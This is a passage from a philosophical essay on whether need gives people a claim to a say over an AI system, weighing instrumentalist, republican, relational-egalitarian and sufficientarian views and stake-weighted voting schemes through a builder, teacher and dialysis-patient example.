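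Li objects that symbolism alone cannot justify equal votes. If the vote's symbolic meaning has no moral force, then the people who fought for the vote had no sound moral reason to do so. If it has moral force, something must explain why. Li considers the reply that some conventions need no deeper explanation. Mourners wear black to show respect, for example, and red would have done as well if the custom had been different. Li answers that voting differs from mourning dress because it helps to decide which laws the state will enforce, so citizens can reasonably ask for a better justification than custom. Li is right, but the better justification could still be that equal votes lead to better laws, which an instrumentalist can accept.

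The symbolic argument is weaker still for AI, because no society yet treats a share in controlling an AI system as a sign of equal standing. That could change if AI systems took over decisions that voters now make.

Dworkin later moved away from judging democracy purely by its results. His *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990) describes democracy as something citizens do together, much as the musicians in an orchestra each mean to contribute to the group's performance. People who only benefit from good decisions are like the orchestra's audience, who hear the music but take no part in playing it.

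### Control over one's own life

A person can control an AI system without exercising power over other people. Suppose the patient has her own copy of the system, which reminds her to take her tablets, plans her meals and explains her blood tests. When she tells it to stop warning her about salt, she exercises no power over anyone else.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. When only one person has a stake, as with her thoughts, movements and bodily integrity, the decision should be hers alone. Arneson's mountain example suggests the same. In one version the novices can untie themselves and go their own way, at slight extra risk to themselves and without burdening the climbers. Arneson assumes that they are free to go, because he wants to show that the reason for letting the climbers decide is to protect other people, not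 to protect the novices from themselves.

The argument still allows the patient to control a copy that affects only her. But her claim to this control doesn't come from her need, because the builder is in good health and has just as strong a claim to run her own diary.

Few systems would stay private for long. If the patient tells her copy to get her the earliest dialysis appointment, and every other patient does the same, somebody has to make rules for the copies. Limiting a patient's copy is an exercise of power over that patient, so whoever makes the rules owes each patient a justification.

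The case is harder if the system can identify what is good for the patient more reliably than she can, and she refuses dialysis. Arneson's premise doesn't settle whether the system may override her, because it makes good results necessary for justified power but not sufficient. Someone could accept all four steps and still believe that people have a right to refuse treatment. Anyone who thought good results were sufficient would have to accept that a reliable enough system may treat her by force.

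In an election with millions of voters, one vote almost never decides the result, so it seems strange to call it power over others and to ask what good it does. Instrumentalists can reply that they are judging the rule that gives everyone a vote. That rule clearly settles who has power over whom.

### Who judges the results?

The claim that only results can justify power is plausible for a parent or a doctor. Joseph Raz extended it to authority in general. He held, roughly, that an authority's decisions are sound when people would act better by following them than by deciding for themselves. A patient who lets an expert system set her dialysis dose accepts its authority on this basis. Andrei Marmor replies in *Authority, Equality and Democracy* that political legitimacy also depends on whether the process was fair.

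Suppose the clinic's opening hours would be the same, and suit everyone equally well, whether the builder set them or all three people voted. Someone who looks only at results must be indifferent between the two arrangements. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on democracy identifies a related commitment that many people would reject: if instrumentalists take away some of a person's power in order to improve decisions, they must hold that the loss of power is no moral loss at all.

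Arneson grants that one could value fairness apart from results without valuing votes in the same way. If only one of two people can have something, and neither has the better claim, it may be right to give each an equal chance, even if this leads to somewhat worse results. But anyone who accepts that a coin toss can be fair in itself and denies this of a vote has to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that a vote lets the winners command the losers, while a coin toss gives neither person power over the other.

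Disagreement about what counts as a good result also challenges the premise. Suppose the builder wants the system to spend a surplus on research that may save lives in thirty years, the teacher wants better schools, and the patient wants home nursing for people who are dying. Each sincerely believes that her plan would have the best results. They cannot settle who should decide by asking what would work best, because they disagree about that. Even people who accept the same theory of justice can differ over who gets treatment, as the choice of the function g showed earlier.

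Several philosophers conclude that people who disagree in this way should have an equal say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Singer argued that anyone who insists on her own plan is in effect claiming to be a dictator over a life that others share. These claims cannot all succeed, and an equal vote is a fair compromise among them. Thomas Christiano adds that people are biased and often mistaken about one another's interests, and that everyone has a fundamental interest in being able to see that others treat her as an equal. The patient can check that she has one vote out of three, but she has no comparable way to check that the builder is weighing her interests properly. Waldron, in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, calls participation in making the laws "the right of rights". He argues that recognising someone as having rights already expresses some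 confidence in her ability to think responsibly about how her interests relate to other people's.

Instrumentalists can answer that the same disagreement arises over procedures. The builder may think that votes should be weighted by expertise, and the patient that they should be weighted by need. To settle that by a vote, they must first agree on how to weight those votes, and so on without end. Defenders of an equal say must at some point insist that equality is the right standard, although some people reject it. Instrumentalists may then ask why they can't insist on good results in the same way.

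Instrumentalists can also try to judge a political system without first choosing a theory of justice. Bennett (2017), in *Democracy and its relationship with the market*, defends an "impartial instrumentalism", which favours whatever political system best promotes the knowledge and moral motivation of those who make decisions. Bennett thinks democracy does this best. Arneson is less hopeful about such neutral standards. A test could pick out people who reason well about means and ends, but they could use that skill for bad purposes, and nobody knows how to test moral judgement neutrally. He considers giving power instead to a party committed to one theory, such as Rawls's principles without the democratic rights. But every party believes its own theory is right, so the original disagreement returns.

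The case for an equal say seems stronger on this point. Instrumentalists are right that every procedure rests on some controversial assumptions, but under an equal vote at least nobody has to accept that a rival's values are better than her own. However, the argument gives the patient the same share as the builder, because both disagree with other people, and her need does not increase her share. It is also weakest where need is most urgent. The three may never agree about research, schools and nursing, but hardly anyone doubts that a person with failing kidneys is better off with dialysis. Disagreement is a good reason to share decisions about what the system should do after it has met such needs, but a weaker reason to vote on the dialysis itself.

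### People who cannot exercise control

Infants seem to count against the view, held by some philosophers, that need is a claim to more than good results because people also need a say. A newborn needs more from other people than almost any adult does, but she cannot vote, instruct an AI system or dismiss anyone. The same is true of some people with profound cognitive disabilities, of animals, and of people not yet born. If need by itself gave people a claim to exercise control, these would be among the strongest claimants, even though they could not exercise it.

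The cases show only that need is not enough to give someone a claim to exercise control in person. Need might still give such a claim to people who are able to exercise control. Similarly, a right to education gives a child a claim to books only once she can make some use of them. The patient can read, argue and vote, so we can learn little about her situation from the baby's.

Someone could also hold control on the baby's behalf, as a trustee does when a baby owns a house and the trustee collects the rent. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose something similar for political power. They hold that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stake, and that people should represent themselves whenever they can. Those who are not yet competent, or only partly so, should have power in proportion to their competence, and a trustee should hold the rest. The trustee should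 be whoever is most likely to take correct account of the person's interests. Suppose an adult with a boy's stake in a decision about his clinic would get ten votes, and the rules treat someone of the boy's age as three-tenths competent. The boy would cast three votes and his trustee seven.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure competence only where a society can do so in a publicly defensible way. Age is a rough measure of children's competence, but it stigmatises nobody because everyone passes through childhood. They would count everyone above a threshold as equally competent, because public rankings of adults would be unreliable and humiliating. They think people who cannot assess or advance their own interests will inevitably lose the vote, though they suspect that modern societies are too paternalistic towards people with milder disabilities.

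Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let the whole electorate represent children on the main political issues, and future generations too, rather than simply give parents extra votes. Parents are usually good judges of what their child needs this week, but they have no special insight into her political interests decades from now. The awkward consequence is that spreading a child's share evenly over all voters can never change a result unless they also change their minds for her sake. If a baby joins the three-person case and her vote is divided equally among the adults, each of them has one and a third votes, and option Z wins by two and two-thirds to one and a third instead of two to one. A trustee who answered for the baby alone could change the result.

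An instrumentalist can accept all of this. The baby decides nothing, and the trustee is given votes to get her better results, so the trustee's share of control rests on a claim to good outcomes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say as much when they endorse, in this context, Arneson's description of power over others as stewardship.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, challenges the use of trustees for disabled people. It requires states to recognise that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and to provide any support they need to exercise it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention interpreted the article as calling on states to replace substituted decision-making, in which a guardian decides in the person's best interests, with supported decision-making, in which she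 decides with help. Help might be a plain-language document, more time, or a friend who understands her gestures. If serious efforts fail to establish what she wants, the committee said, her supporters should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their own view of her interests.

The committee had already applied similar reasoning to voting. Six Hungarians with intellectual disabilities complained to it after automatically losing the vote because they were under guardianship, and in 2013 it found that Hungary had violated their rights. It added that removing the vote after an individual assessment would also be discrimination, which rules out the kind of threshold that Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend. Some governments interpret Article 12 less strictly. When Australia and Canada ratified the convention, both declared that they understood it to permit substituted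 decisions in some circumstances.

The committee's position is convincing for the many people who could express a preference with help but have been silenced by their guardians. It is harder to apply to someone who has never communicated a preference about anything beyond immediate comfort. Interpreting her will about how an AI system should allocate care would mean asking what would be good for her, which is what a trustee does. An AI system might one day read her gestures very well, but if it also allocated her care, nobody independent would be interpreting her complaints about it.

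Supported decision-making cannot help the unborn, and it could help animals only in small matters, such as which food or shelter they prefer. Without a trustee, they would have nobody to act for them. It would be a mistake to treat the patient as if she were in that position, or to assume that a disabled person is in that position before anyone has tried to find out what she wants.

### A perfect steward

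Would anyone have a claim to control an AI system that met every need without error and always would? Such a system would identify what the patient needs before she does and provide it, and nobody's instructions could improve its decisions.

Instrumentalists have to say that need gives people a claim to a share of control only where their control would improve the results, and here it cannot. The builder has no claim either. If her instructions could only make matters worse for other people, she should give up the power to issue them. On their view, it would also be wrong to hold a public vote if it would lead to even slightly worse decisions overall. If a vote would change nothing, they have no reason to support or oppose it. Their conclusion concerns power over other people, so it does not follow that the patient must let the system run her private life.

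A system could meet every need, however, without producing the best results. People want many things they don't need, and other ways of making decisions might provide more of them. John Stuart Mill thought that taking part in government made people more active and more inclined to think for themselves. People who had everything they needed but decided nothing might become passive. An instrumentalist who counted this as a bad result would not call the steward perfect until it had remedied the passivity, perhaps by letting people make some of the decisions, including some bad ones.

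It also does not follow that anyone should hand power to an actual AI system. Instrumentalists compare the results they can reasonably expect, and Arneson warns that finding a fault in democracy does not show that some alternative would be better. People deciding whether to trust a system would have to consider that it might only seem perfect, and that they might be unable to take control back if they were wrong. The thought experiment excludes that possibility, so we can use it to judge whether control matters apart from its results, but not whether anyone should give up control.

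Suppose the patient knows that the steward will never fail her but still wants a vote over it. If a vote would please her and harm nobody, an instrumentalist who counts satisfied wants among good results should let her have it, as he would anything else she wanted that harmed nobody. But if there were only one vote to give, and it would do more good if the builder had it, he should give it to the builder.

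## Whether having a say is itself a need

If the patient still wants a vote even when the system will never fail her, she may want something she doesn't need. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that a person who receives every service she needs can still have an unmet need because other people decide everything for her. Some say she lacks autonomy, others freedom from another person's power, and others equal standing with the people around her.

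### Autonomy as a basic need

The patient can still have the autonomy that Doyal and Gough count as a basic need, even without a vote. But they also describe a higher level, critical autonomy, which is the ability to question the rules of one's society and join with others in changing them. They think people need political freedom to exercise it. An AI system that allocates clinic places and housing sets some of the rules the patient lives by. If only the builder can change these rules, the patient can question them but not help change them.

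Even so, this argument supports free speech and the right to organise more clearly than a right to vote. The women who campaigned for the vote helped change the law without having one. The patient might change the system's rules in the same way, if the builder is open to persuasion.

Axelsen and Nielsen (2015), in *Freedom from Duress*, give political freedom a firmer place. They hold that people have enough when they are free from significant pressure against succeeding in each central area of life. These areas include health, housing, education, critical thought, respectful social relations and political freedom. Each has its own threshold, and a surplus in one cannot make up for a shortfall in another. On their view, a patient with excellent dialysis but no political freedom does not have enough.

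Axelsen and Nielsen defend this with two imaginary societies whose citizens are equally content. In Succeedia, everyone has enough in every central area. In Squandaria, many people lack good health or have never learned to think critically, but they make up the lost contentment with fantastic opportunities for counting blades of grass. Succeedia does seem better, so contentment cannot compensate for everything. But the example doesn't show that political freedom belongs on the list alongside health. They say their standard is more ambitious than meeting basic needs, which "frees people to survive", and they class political freedom among the more complex interests that all human beings share. Calling political freedom a need therefore uses the word more broadly than they do.

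### Dependence on a kind master

A slave with an indulgent master may do as he likes, but only because his master lets him. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit argues that the master still dominates the slave, because he could interfere at will in the slave's basic choices even if he never does. Pettit takes the idea from a long line of republicans, meaning admirers of the Roman Republic. One of them, Algernon Sidney, wrote in the seventeenth century that whoever serves "the best and gentlest man in the world" is still a slave.

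In 1766 the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax that American colonists hated, but declared that it had full power to make laws for them. The colonists had the outcome they wanted, but the declaration still enraged them. A builder who pays for a patient's dialysis while keeping the power to stop is in a similar position to Parliament. Pettit would not be satisfied even if kindness were a settled part of the builder's character, because the patient would still depend on the builder's will, and even virtuous people can become corrupt or act against their better judgement.

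Pettit's conclusion is about freedom and legitimacy. It supports a claim about need only if living under unchecked power is a serious harm even when nobody uses the power. This is plausible if the power changes how the patient behaves. If she knows the builder can end her treatment, she may flatter the builder, hide her complaints and keep quiet about politics. It is less plausible if she doesn't know about the power and her life would be the same without it. Pettit counts that as domination too, but on Colton's test she needs to escape it only if it makes her life go worse in some way.

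A majority vote would not solve the problem. Pettit thinks that a state which just carries out the majority's will dominates everyone who doesn't share it, so a patient who loses every ballot by two to one now has two masters instead of one. He wants citizens to share equally in a system of control whose terms everyone can accept. In one arrangement he describes, committee members must defend their proposals with reasons that are relevant to everybody, and they risk ridicule if they can say only that a proposal benefits their own side. By his test, control is effective enough if people who lose a decision can regard it as tough luck, like a natural accident, with no cause for resentment. The patient could perhaps see it that way if the builder and the teacher refused to fund the clinic because the money would save more lives elsewhere, but not if they refused because they wanted the money.

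Pettit briefly considers handing government to a robot that has no will and does whatever citizens would wish. He dismisses this partly because no robot could keep the law up to date as technology and people's interests change, which is a risky prediction about machines. His stronger reason is that somebody has to decide to install the robot, and unless people can later question that decision, they live under the will of whoever made it.

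### Standing as an equal

Suppose two friends eat out every week and one always picks the restaurant. She picks so well that the other never has a bad meal. The second friend could still object that they don't decide as equals. Relational egalitarians think justice is largely about complaints like this. Elizabeth Anderson, one of the best known, argues that the point of equality is to end relationships in which some people rank above others, rather than to even out what people have. According to Lovett and Zuehl's *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Niko Kolodny regards unequal political power as an objectionable hierarchy, similar to a hereditary caste.

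Iris Marion Young extended the idea beyond governments. As Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) explain in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, she thought a good life includes helping to decide what one does and under what conditions. People suffer domination, in her sense, when others can set these conditions for them "without reciprocation". This describes the patient well, since the builder's choices shape her daily life and she has no comparable influence over those the builder lives under.

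However, removing the builder's power would end this inequality as effectively as sharing it. Kolodny accepts that a rigid constitution written by people now dead does not in itself threaten democratic values. Suppose the builder permanently fixed the system's objective and destroyed her only means of changing it. She and the patient would then be equals in relation to the system, though the patient would have no more say than before. Relational equality gives the patient a strong claim against others controlling the system without her, but a weaker claim to control it herself.

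### Enough of a say

Someone who thinks the patient still lacks something in that case can argue that she has too little say. This view, political sufficiency, sets a threshold for power, as other sufficientarian views do for income or health. It differs from political equality, which holds that everyone should have the same say.

Its defenders point out that the best-known injustices in the history of voting involved both inequality and insufficiency. Where only men or property owners could vote, everyone else had less say than the voters because they had no say at all. A theorist who cites these cases to argue that everyone must have an equal say may have shown only that everyone must have some say.

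We can separate the two complaints by imagining five million voters with one vote each, except for one person, chosen at random, who has two. In the reverse case, everyone has two votes except one person, who has one. The reverse case seems worse, and a natural explanation is that that person has too little say, whereas it is unclear that anyone in the first case does. Egalitarians could reply that almost five million people have more say than the disadvantaged voter in the reverse case, while only one person has more say than each disadvantaged voter in the first. But that count would make the first case as bad as a dictatorship in which one person has the only vote, because there too only one person has more say than each of the others.

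People who care only about equality have no reason to prefer a society in which everyone votes to one in which nobody does. David Estlund raises a related worry about debates. If one side gets 50 minutes and the other 60, the debate is unequal, but it may be far better than one in which each side gets two minutes.

The threshold is hard to set because the patient's power depends on how many votes the others have, which makes power a positional good. If the builder had three votes and the teacher and the patient one each, the builder would win every ballot, and the patient's vote could never change the result, even though she still had one. For this reason, some political sufficientarians conclude that only an equal vote is enough. Axelsen and Nielsen reach a similar conclusion by imagining a society that gives its aristocrats a second vote. The plebs, who keep one each, lose influence, and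 the law also labels them inferior decision-makers.

If enough always means equal, critics may wonder what the idea of sufficiency adds. Its defenders answer that it better explains why votes matter, since it condemns a society in which nobody has a vote. But enough may not always mean equal. Under first-past-the-post elections, for example, votes in closely fought districts matter more than votes in safe ones, and many voters know this without losing their self-respect. A threshold below equality would let the builder keep more control than the patient, provided the patient had enough.

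Another objection concerns large populations. If three people vote independently and each is as likely to vote yes as no, each casts the deciding vote half the time. Among five million such voters the chance is about 1 in 2,800, and among eight billion it is about 1 in 112,000. In a large enough group, perhaps nobody has enough of a say, even if everyone has an equal say. Defenders of political sufficiency accept this and infer that there may be limits to how large a self-governing group should be. Such limits would be a problem for an AI system that served the whole world, since the world's population might exceed them.

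### What could count as enough over an AI system

How much say is enough presumably depends on what the system does. Someone who dislikes a film recommender has enough control if she can switch it off. The patient cannot safely switch off the system that allocates dialysis. For her, enough would plausibly include a way to raise a question, a hearing before the others decide, a vote on the system's objective, and an appeal that can reverse decisions about her own care. These powers depend on one another, because a vote gives her little control if the builder chooses all the options. She should also have a realistic chance of being on the winning side some of the time.

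Small groups may need more than a proportional share to have any influence. If dialysis patients were one per cent of the population, a proportional board of twenty would have no seat for them. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes proportional representation from a threshold number of representatives, the number needed to express a group's views effectively. On a board of twenty, the threshold might be one or two seats.

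People also differ in what they need to use their say. The patient may need transport, shorter meetings and someone to explain the technical papers, none of which the builder needs. Giving both of them enough of a say therefore requires spending more on the patient.

Wielinga and Buijsman, who reach similar requirements, argue that the main basis for sharing control of AI should be relational reasons rather than better outcomes. If outcomes were the only reason, it would be right to stop sharing control as soon as another arrangement worked better. One of their arguments draws on psychological research that found people judge a procedure fairer when they can be heard and when those in charge are visibly willing to consider their needs. The other draws on Young and applies, for example, to Dutch civil servants, who have developed algorithms that affect people's lives without involving the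 public in the decision.

An elected parliament doesn't automatically solve this. The philosophers Wielinga and Buijsman imagine a law that permits generative AI only if its output carries a watermark. Voters could support that law without agreeing that companies may replace translators with AI. Wielinga and Buijsman want people to have a voice in such choices too, with explicit representation for oppressed groups, and they doubt that majority voting alone would give minorities enough weight.

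They also recognise that participation can exploit people. The patient might spend her few good hours on a committee whose main effect is to help the builder sell the system. Their remedies include paying participants and focusing on governance, where people gain power, rather than on design, where they mostly supply knowledge. For people too ill to take part, they recommend other ways of representing their needs and interests. This is sensible, but it makes these people's claim look much more like a claim to good outcomes.

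### Whether people value control apart from results

Wielinga and Buijsman cite an experiment that Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*. In 23 sessions, 71 people divided snacks in groups of two to seven. Each participant told an algorithm how much she wanted each item, and it proposed a division. The researchers explained how the algorithm worked and showed everyone's preferences. Participants could then try out other divisions on their own, discuss them as a group and change the result.

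The explanation had mixed effects, because some people discovered that others had done much better. The chance to change the division had a clearer effect. Only 22 per cent of the groups made a change, but every group thought the algorithm's division was fair afterwards.

On one reading, people valued being heard. One participant said in an interview that the division began to feel fairer during the discussion because there were "people behind the words". On the other, participants tried alternatives, found nothing better and concluded that the algorithm had done well. Seventeen said something like this. Wielinga and Buijsman favour the first reading but admit the second is possible.

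Each reading is probably true of some participants. The experiment cannot separate them, because everyone went through the same stages in the same order and got the power to change the result at the same time as a face-to-face discussion. A better test would give some groups a discussion without any power, and others a demonstration that no better division existed. The participants also didn't need the chocolate, and people may feel differently about something they do need, such as dialysis.

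The interviews also suggest that formal control can be hard to use. In one group, two people agreed that one should give an item to the other, who valued it more. They kept the original division after a third person pointed out how much the trade would lower the giver's score. Another participant thought people would have been less satisfied if a person had divided the snacks, because with an algorithm there was nobody to blame. This is a concern for anyone who uses Pettit's test, since an algorithm can make a decision feel like bad luck even though somebody chose the rule behind it.

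More recently, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied how people react when a collective decision goes against them. An AI interviewer asked participants about their lives and their views on policies such as a higher minimum wage. The researchers also built a display that showed where people stood on each proposal and played recordings of them describing their experiences. In a randomised experiment, 181 people faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate, and they trusted and understood others more. The display did not consistently make them more curious about others or more willing to engage with them.

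The display gave nobody more power over the decisions, so people can come to see decisions as more legitimate without gaining any control over them. This helps societies in which someone must lose each decision, but a builder could use the same method to reconcile the patient to losing every time. Such studies can show what people find fair, but they cannot show that someone without a say suffers a serious harm, which the claim of need requires.

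### The same claim for rich and poor

Suppose the patient has a wealthy, healthy neighbour who also has no say over the system. The neighbour lives by rules she has no part in changing and ranks below the builder in every decision about them. If these are good reasons to give the patient a say, they apply to the neighbour too.

The arguments don't support a larger share for the patient. Pettit says that anyone who seeks special control over the state is seeking to dominate others. If the patient alone directed the system, the builder would live under the patient's power. Relational egalitarians want the two to have equal power, and political sufficientarians want each to have enough. Kymlicka's threshold can give a small group more seats than its numbers alone would, but it could do the same for a small group with no special need, such as yacht owners.

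Young's theory comes closest to favouring the disadvantaged, because it calls for special representation for oppressed groups. Oppression would otherwise silence them, so the extra representation is meant to give their voice its proper weight. Kidney failure is not in itself oppression, although sick people may also be poor or powerless in ways that Young would count as oppression.

Need does make a difference to the argument from domination. The neighbour could buy treatment elsewhere if she fell ill, but only one system will treat the patient, so its builder has more power over the patient. If only some people can be given a say at first, this is a reason to start with those who depend on the system most. But a second clinic or a larger income would also make the patient less dependent, without giving her any control over the builder's system. Pettit would add that a second clinic frees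 her only if its owner doesn't dominate her too.

### One's own life and a shared system

Instrumentalists can grant that autonomy is a need but say that the patient gets all the autonomy she needs from control over her private life. She alone decides whether to refuse a treatment, but a vote is decided by all three people, so she may get the opposite of what she chose. Kolodny, though not an instrumentalist, makes the same objection to treating democracy as a form of autonomy.

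One answer is that the shared system determines which private choices she has. She cannot choose home dialysis if the system's objective rules out paying for it. Instrumentalists can reply that this gives her a claim to good options, and that a generous steward would provide them.

Lovett and Zuehl give a better answer by arguing that people can be joint authors of something none of them controls alone. They hold that people share an intention when each aims at their doing something together, has a plan to contribute that fits with the others' plans, and will do her part only if enough of the others will do theirs. Two people who paint a house this way are both authors of its colour. If the patient and thousands of others vote for a dialysis programme and win, they are its joint authors, even though the programme would have passed without her vote. They think the size of the electorate matters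 less than it seems, because the whole group's influence is what counts.

To show that this authorship has value of its own, they imagine that a reliable deity creates an algorithm that produces perfectly just laws. If it replaced the legislature, nobody would dominate anybody, and everyone would be equally powerless. They think people would still have lost something, and that neither domination nor inequality can explain the loss. The example offers little else to persuade readers who don't share this intuition.

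Lovett and Zuehl accept that people who lose a vote are not authors of the result, and that permanent minorities have relatively little of the autonomy that comes from joint authorship. Losers can still be authors of a broader policy they support. The patient might share in the decision that the system should provide health care while losing every vote on the dialysis budget. But if the builder and the teacher always outvote her on the treatment that keeps her alive, an equal vote gives her the least authorship over the decision that matters most to her.

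Lovett and Zuehl also concede that in a society as unjust as ours there would be weighty reasons to adopt the algorithm. The patient would probably agree, since she cannot be the joint author of anything if she dies for lack of dialysis. Her choice would show that she needs treatment more urgently than a say, but she could still need a say, just as people need food even though they need water more urgently.

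## Giving more votes to those with more at stake or less power

If the builder and the teacher always outvote the patient on her dialysis, an equal vote does her little good. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give her extra votes on that decision, because it affects her more than it affects them. Guerrero, in *Power Inversion Democracy*, would give her extra votes on every decision, because she has less influence than they do apart from voting.

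### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. On their view, money counts only so far as it affects how well a person's life goes, and strong feelings don't entitle anyone to extra votes. When stakes are roughly equal, as they think is the case in a general election, people should have equal votes.

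Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that nobody applies equality of power consistently. If everyone had equal power over every decision, the whole world would vote on where a village puts its bus stop. In practice only the villagers decide, which amounts to giving each villager a weight of one and each outsider a weight of zero. The same reasoning leads them to favour some kind of world government, since many decisions now affect people everywhere. This reasoning would also make national borders a poor guide to who should have a say over an AI system that affects people in many countries.

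Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that equal votes, usually defended as a mark of equal respect, can be disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because people who barely care about a decision can then overrule someone whose life depends on it. They also appeal to autonomy, arguing that a person has more control over her life if she has more power over the decisions that shape it and less over those that hardly affect it.

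Suppose three people vote on three proposals, each of which would give a different one of them ten units of wellbeing and take one unit from each of the other two. With equal votes, every proposal loses two to one, although everybody would be eight units better off if all three passed. If votes are weighted in proportion to stakes, every proposal passes ten to two. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, use a similar case to argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend on how much the decision affects her.

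### A vote that agrees with prioritarianism

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a theorem that connects weighted votes with priority for the worst-off. Let f be a function of the kind prioritarians use, such as the square root. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests, and call f(Iᵢ(x)) her score under x. In a choice between x and y, give each person

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

votes, which is the gap between her two scores. If everyone votes for whichever option serves her interests better, the winner is the option with the higher sum of scores. That is the option a prioritarian would choose.

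Everyone who does better under x votes for x, with as many votes as the amount by which x would raise her score, so the total vote for x equals these people's combined gain. Likewise, the total vote for y equals the combined loss, under x, of the people who do better under y. So x wins exactly when the gains from choosing it exceed the losses, that is, when x has the higher sum of scores. People whose scores are the same under both options have no votes, and they don't affect which sum is higher.

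If f is the square root, the choice between paying for dialysis (Y) and spending the money on what the other two want (Z) looks like this.

| | Score under Y | Score under Z | Votes | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 10 | 11 | 1 | Z |
| Teacher | 6 | 7 | 1 | Z |
| Patient | 5 | 2 | 3 | Y |
| Total | 21 | 20 | 5 | Y, by 3 to 2 |

Z won by two to one when votes were equal, but Y wins by one vote when they are weighted, which is the difference between the two sums.

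The patient has three times the builder's votes because f gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off. The two have the same amount of wellbeing at stake, since each would gain 21 units from their favourite option. If votes matched units of wellbeing, the builder and the patient would have 21 each and the teacher 13, and Z would win by 34 to 21. The patient also loses the weighted vote if f instead raises wellbeing to the power of three-quarters.

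She also holds three of the five votes, so nobody else can affect the outcome. Brighouse and Fleurbaey recognise that a person's share of the votes can differ from their power. For example, someone with one vote who faces three people with two votes each can never change a result. They treat proportionality as a guideline rather than an exact formula, and they think the gap matters little in large electorates. Among three people it matters a great deal, since the builder has a fifth of the votes on this decision and no power over it. Someone who holds the political sufficiency view that Bengtson and Nielsen discuss in *Having enough of a say* could object on the builder's behalf. The reply would have to be that the builder will have more votes on other decisions.

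Requiring wider agreement would protect the builder at the patient's expense. In *The Axiom of Consent*, Farzulla (2026) considers a rule that authorises a decision if those who consent hold at least a fraction θ of the total stake. The patient holds three-fifths of the stake, so Y passes if θ is one-half and fails if it is two-thirds. Farzulla's own principle sets θ at 1, so everyone with any stake must consent. The size of each person's stake then makes no difference, and the builder can block the dialysis as easily as the patient can block Z.

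Weighted votes also prevent a well-known failure of majority rule. Suppose the builder prefers research to schools and schools to dialysis, the teacher prefers schools to dialysis and dialysis to research, and the patient prefers dialysis to research and research to schools. With equal votes, research beats schools, schools beat dialysis, and dialysis beats research, each by two to one. No option beats both of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner. Weighted votes cannot produce this cycle, because they rank every option by a single sum. But somebody has to work out a new set of weights for every pair of options. The patient may gain enormously from dialysis over schools and hardly at all from research over schools, so a single weight in between would be too low for the first choice and too high for the second.

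### Why a stake is not a need

Under this scheme, even a destitute man has no votes on whether the patient's clinic opens on Saturdays if the decision doesn't affect him.

People who need nothing can still get many votes. Suppose the only way to pay for dialysis is a levy that would take the builder from 100 units of wellbeing to 36. With the square root as f, the levy would lower her score by 4 and raise the patient's by 3. The builder would win by four votes to three and the patient would go without treatment, even though the levy would leave the builder as well off as the teacher is now. An f that favours the worse off more strongly can reverse this. With f(w) = −1/w, the patient has about twelve times the builder's votes. But no choice of f makes the scheme count needs, because f measures how badly off people are and how much they would gain or lose, and neither is the same as need.

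Angell and Huseby object that Brighouse and Fleurbaey confuse being badly off with being affected. They imagine someone slightly worse off than justice requires outvoting someone whose whole plan of life depends on the decision, even though it barely affects the first person. The theorem doesn't have this result, because a person's weight falls to zero as the decision's effect on her does. The objection applies better to giving poor people more votes in general, a proposal Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention but do not endorse.

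One difficulty for Angell and Huseby is that a rich person with investments everywhere might have a stake in everything. They answer that a large sum of money need not be a strong interest, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. The second answer brings back a kind of priority for the worst-off, but they concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. The worry has a precedent in older voting systems, which, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey recall, excluded people without property partly because only taxpayers were thought to have a stake in political decisions.

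The patient's need supports extra votes for her only on decisions that could leave that need unmet. It gives her no larger share of control over the system as a whole. If the system had to provide dialysis whatever the three decided, her treatment would be secure, and she would have no extra votes on how to spend the rest of the money. She would regain them as soon as anyone proposed ending the guarantee.

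### More votes for the less powerful

Guerrero observes that people with equal votes have very unequal political power. Some can fund campaigns, some have millions of followers, and some influence what other people believe through teaching or journalism. He would give everyone a score that combines their economic, social and epistemic power (influence over what people believe and whom they trust). The score might use dozens of facts, such as income, debts, degrees and social media followers, or only a few broad bands of income and wealth that the tax authorities already know.

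In his simplest version, the state ranks everyone by score and divides the ranking into a hundred groups of equal size. Each person in the most powerful group gets a vote of strength 1, those in the next group get strength 2, and so on up to 100 for the least powerful. The votes of a hundred people, one from each group, add up to 5,050. The less powerful half hold 3,775 of these, or about 75 per cent, and the least powerful 30 per cent could outvote everyone else.

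That is a large difference in voting weight, but existing democracies have large ones too. Guerrero notes that Vermont, with 650,000 people, and California, with about 40 million, each elect two US senators, which gives a Vermonter's vote roughly 62 times the weight of a Californian's. Earlier schemes of unequal voting mostly favoured people at the top of society. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017), a paper about giving more weight to people who have voted well in the past, recounts that Sweden's system of 1866 allowed especially wealthy voters as many as 5,000 votes. Belgium later allowed men who were educated and rich up to three votes.

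Guerrero's main argument is that power inversion brings people closer to equal power overall. With equal votes, the powerful can use their other advantages to get the laws they want, and the vote makes the result look fair. Giving the less powerful more votes would counter those advantages. It would also help politicians give equal consideration to everyone's interests. For Guerrero, this means treating one person's interest in health care like another's, but not like someone's interest in a $500 bottle of wine.

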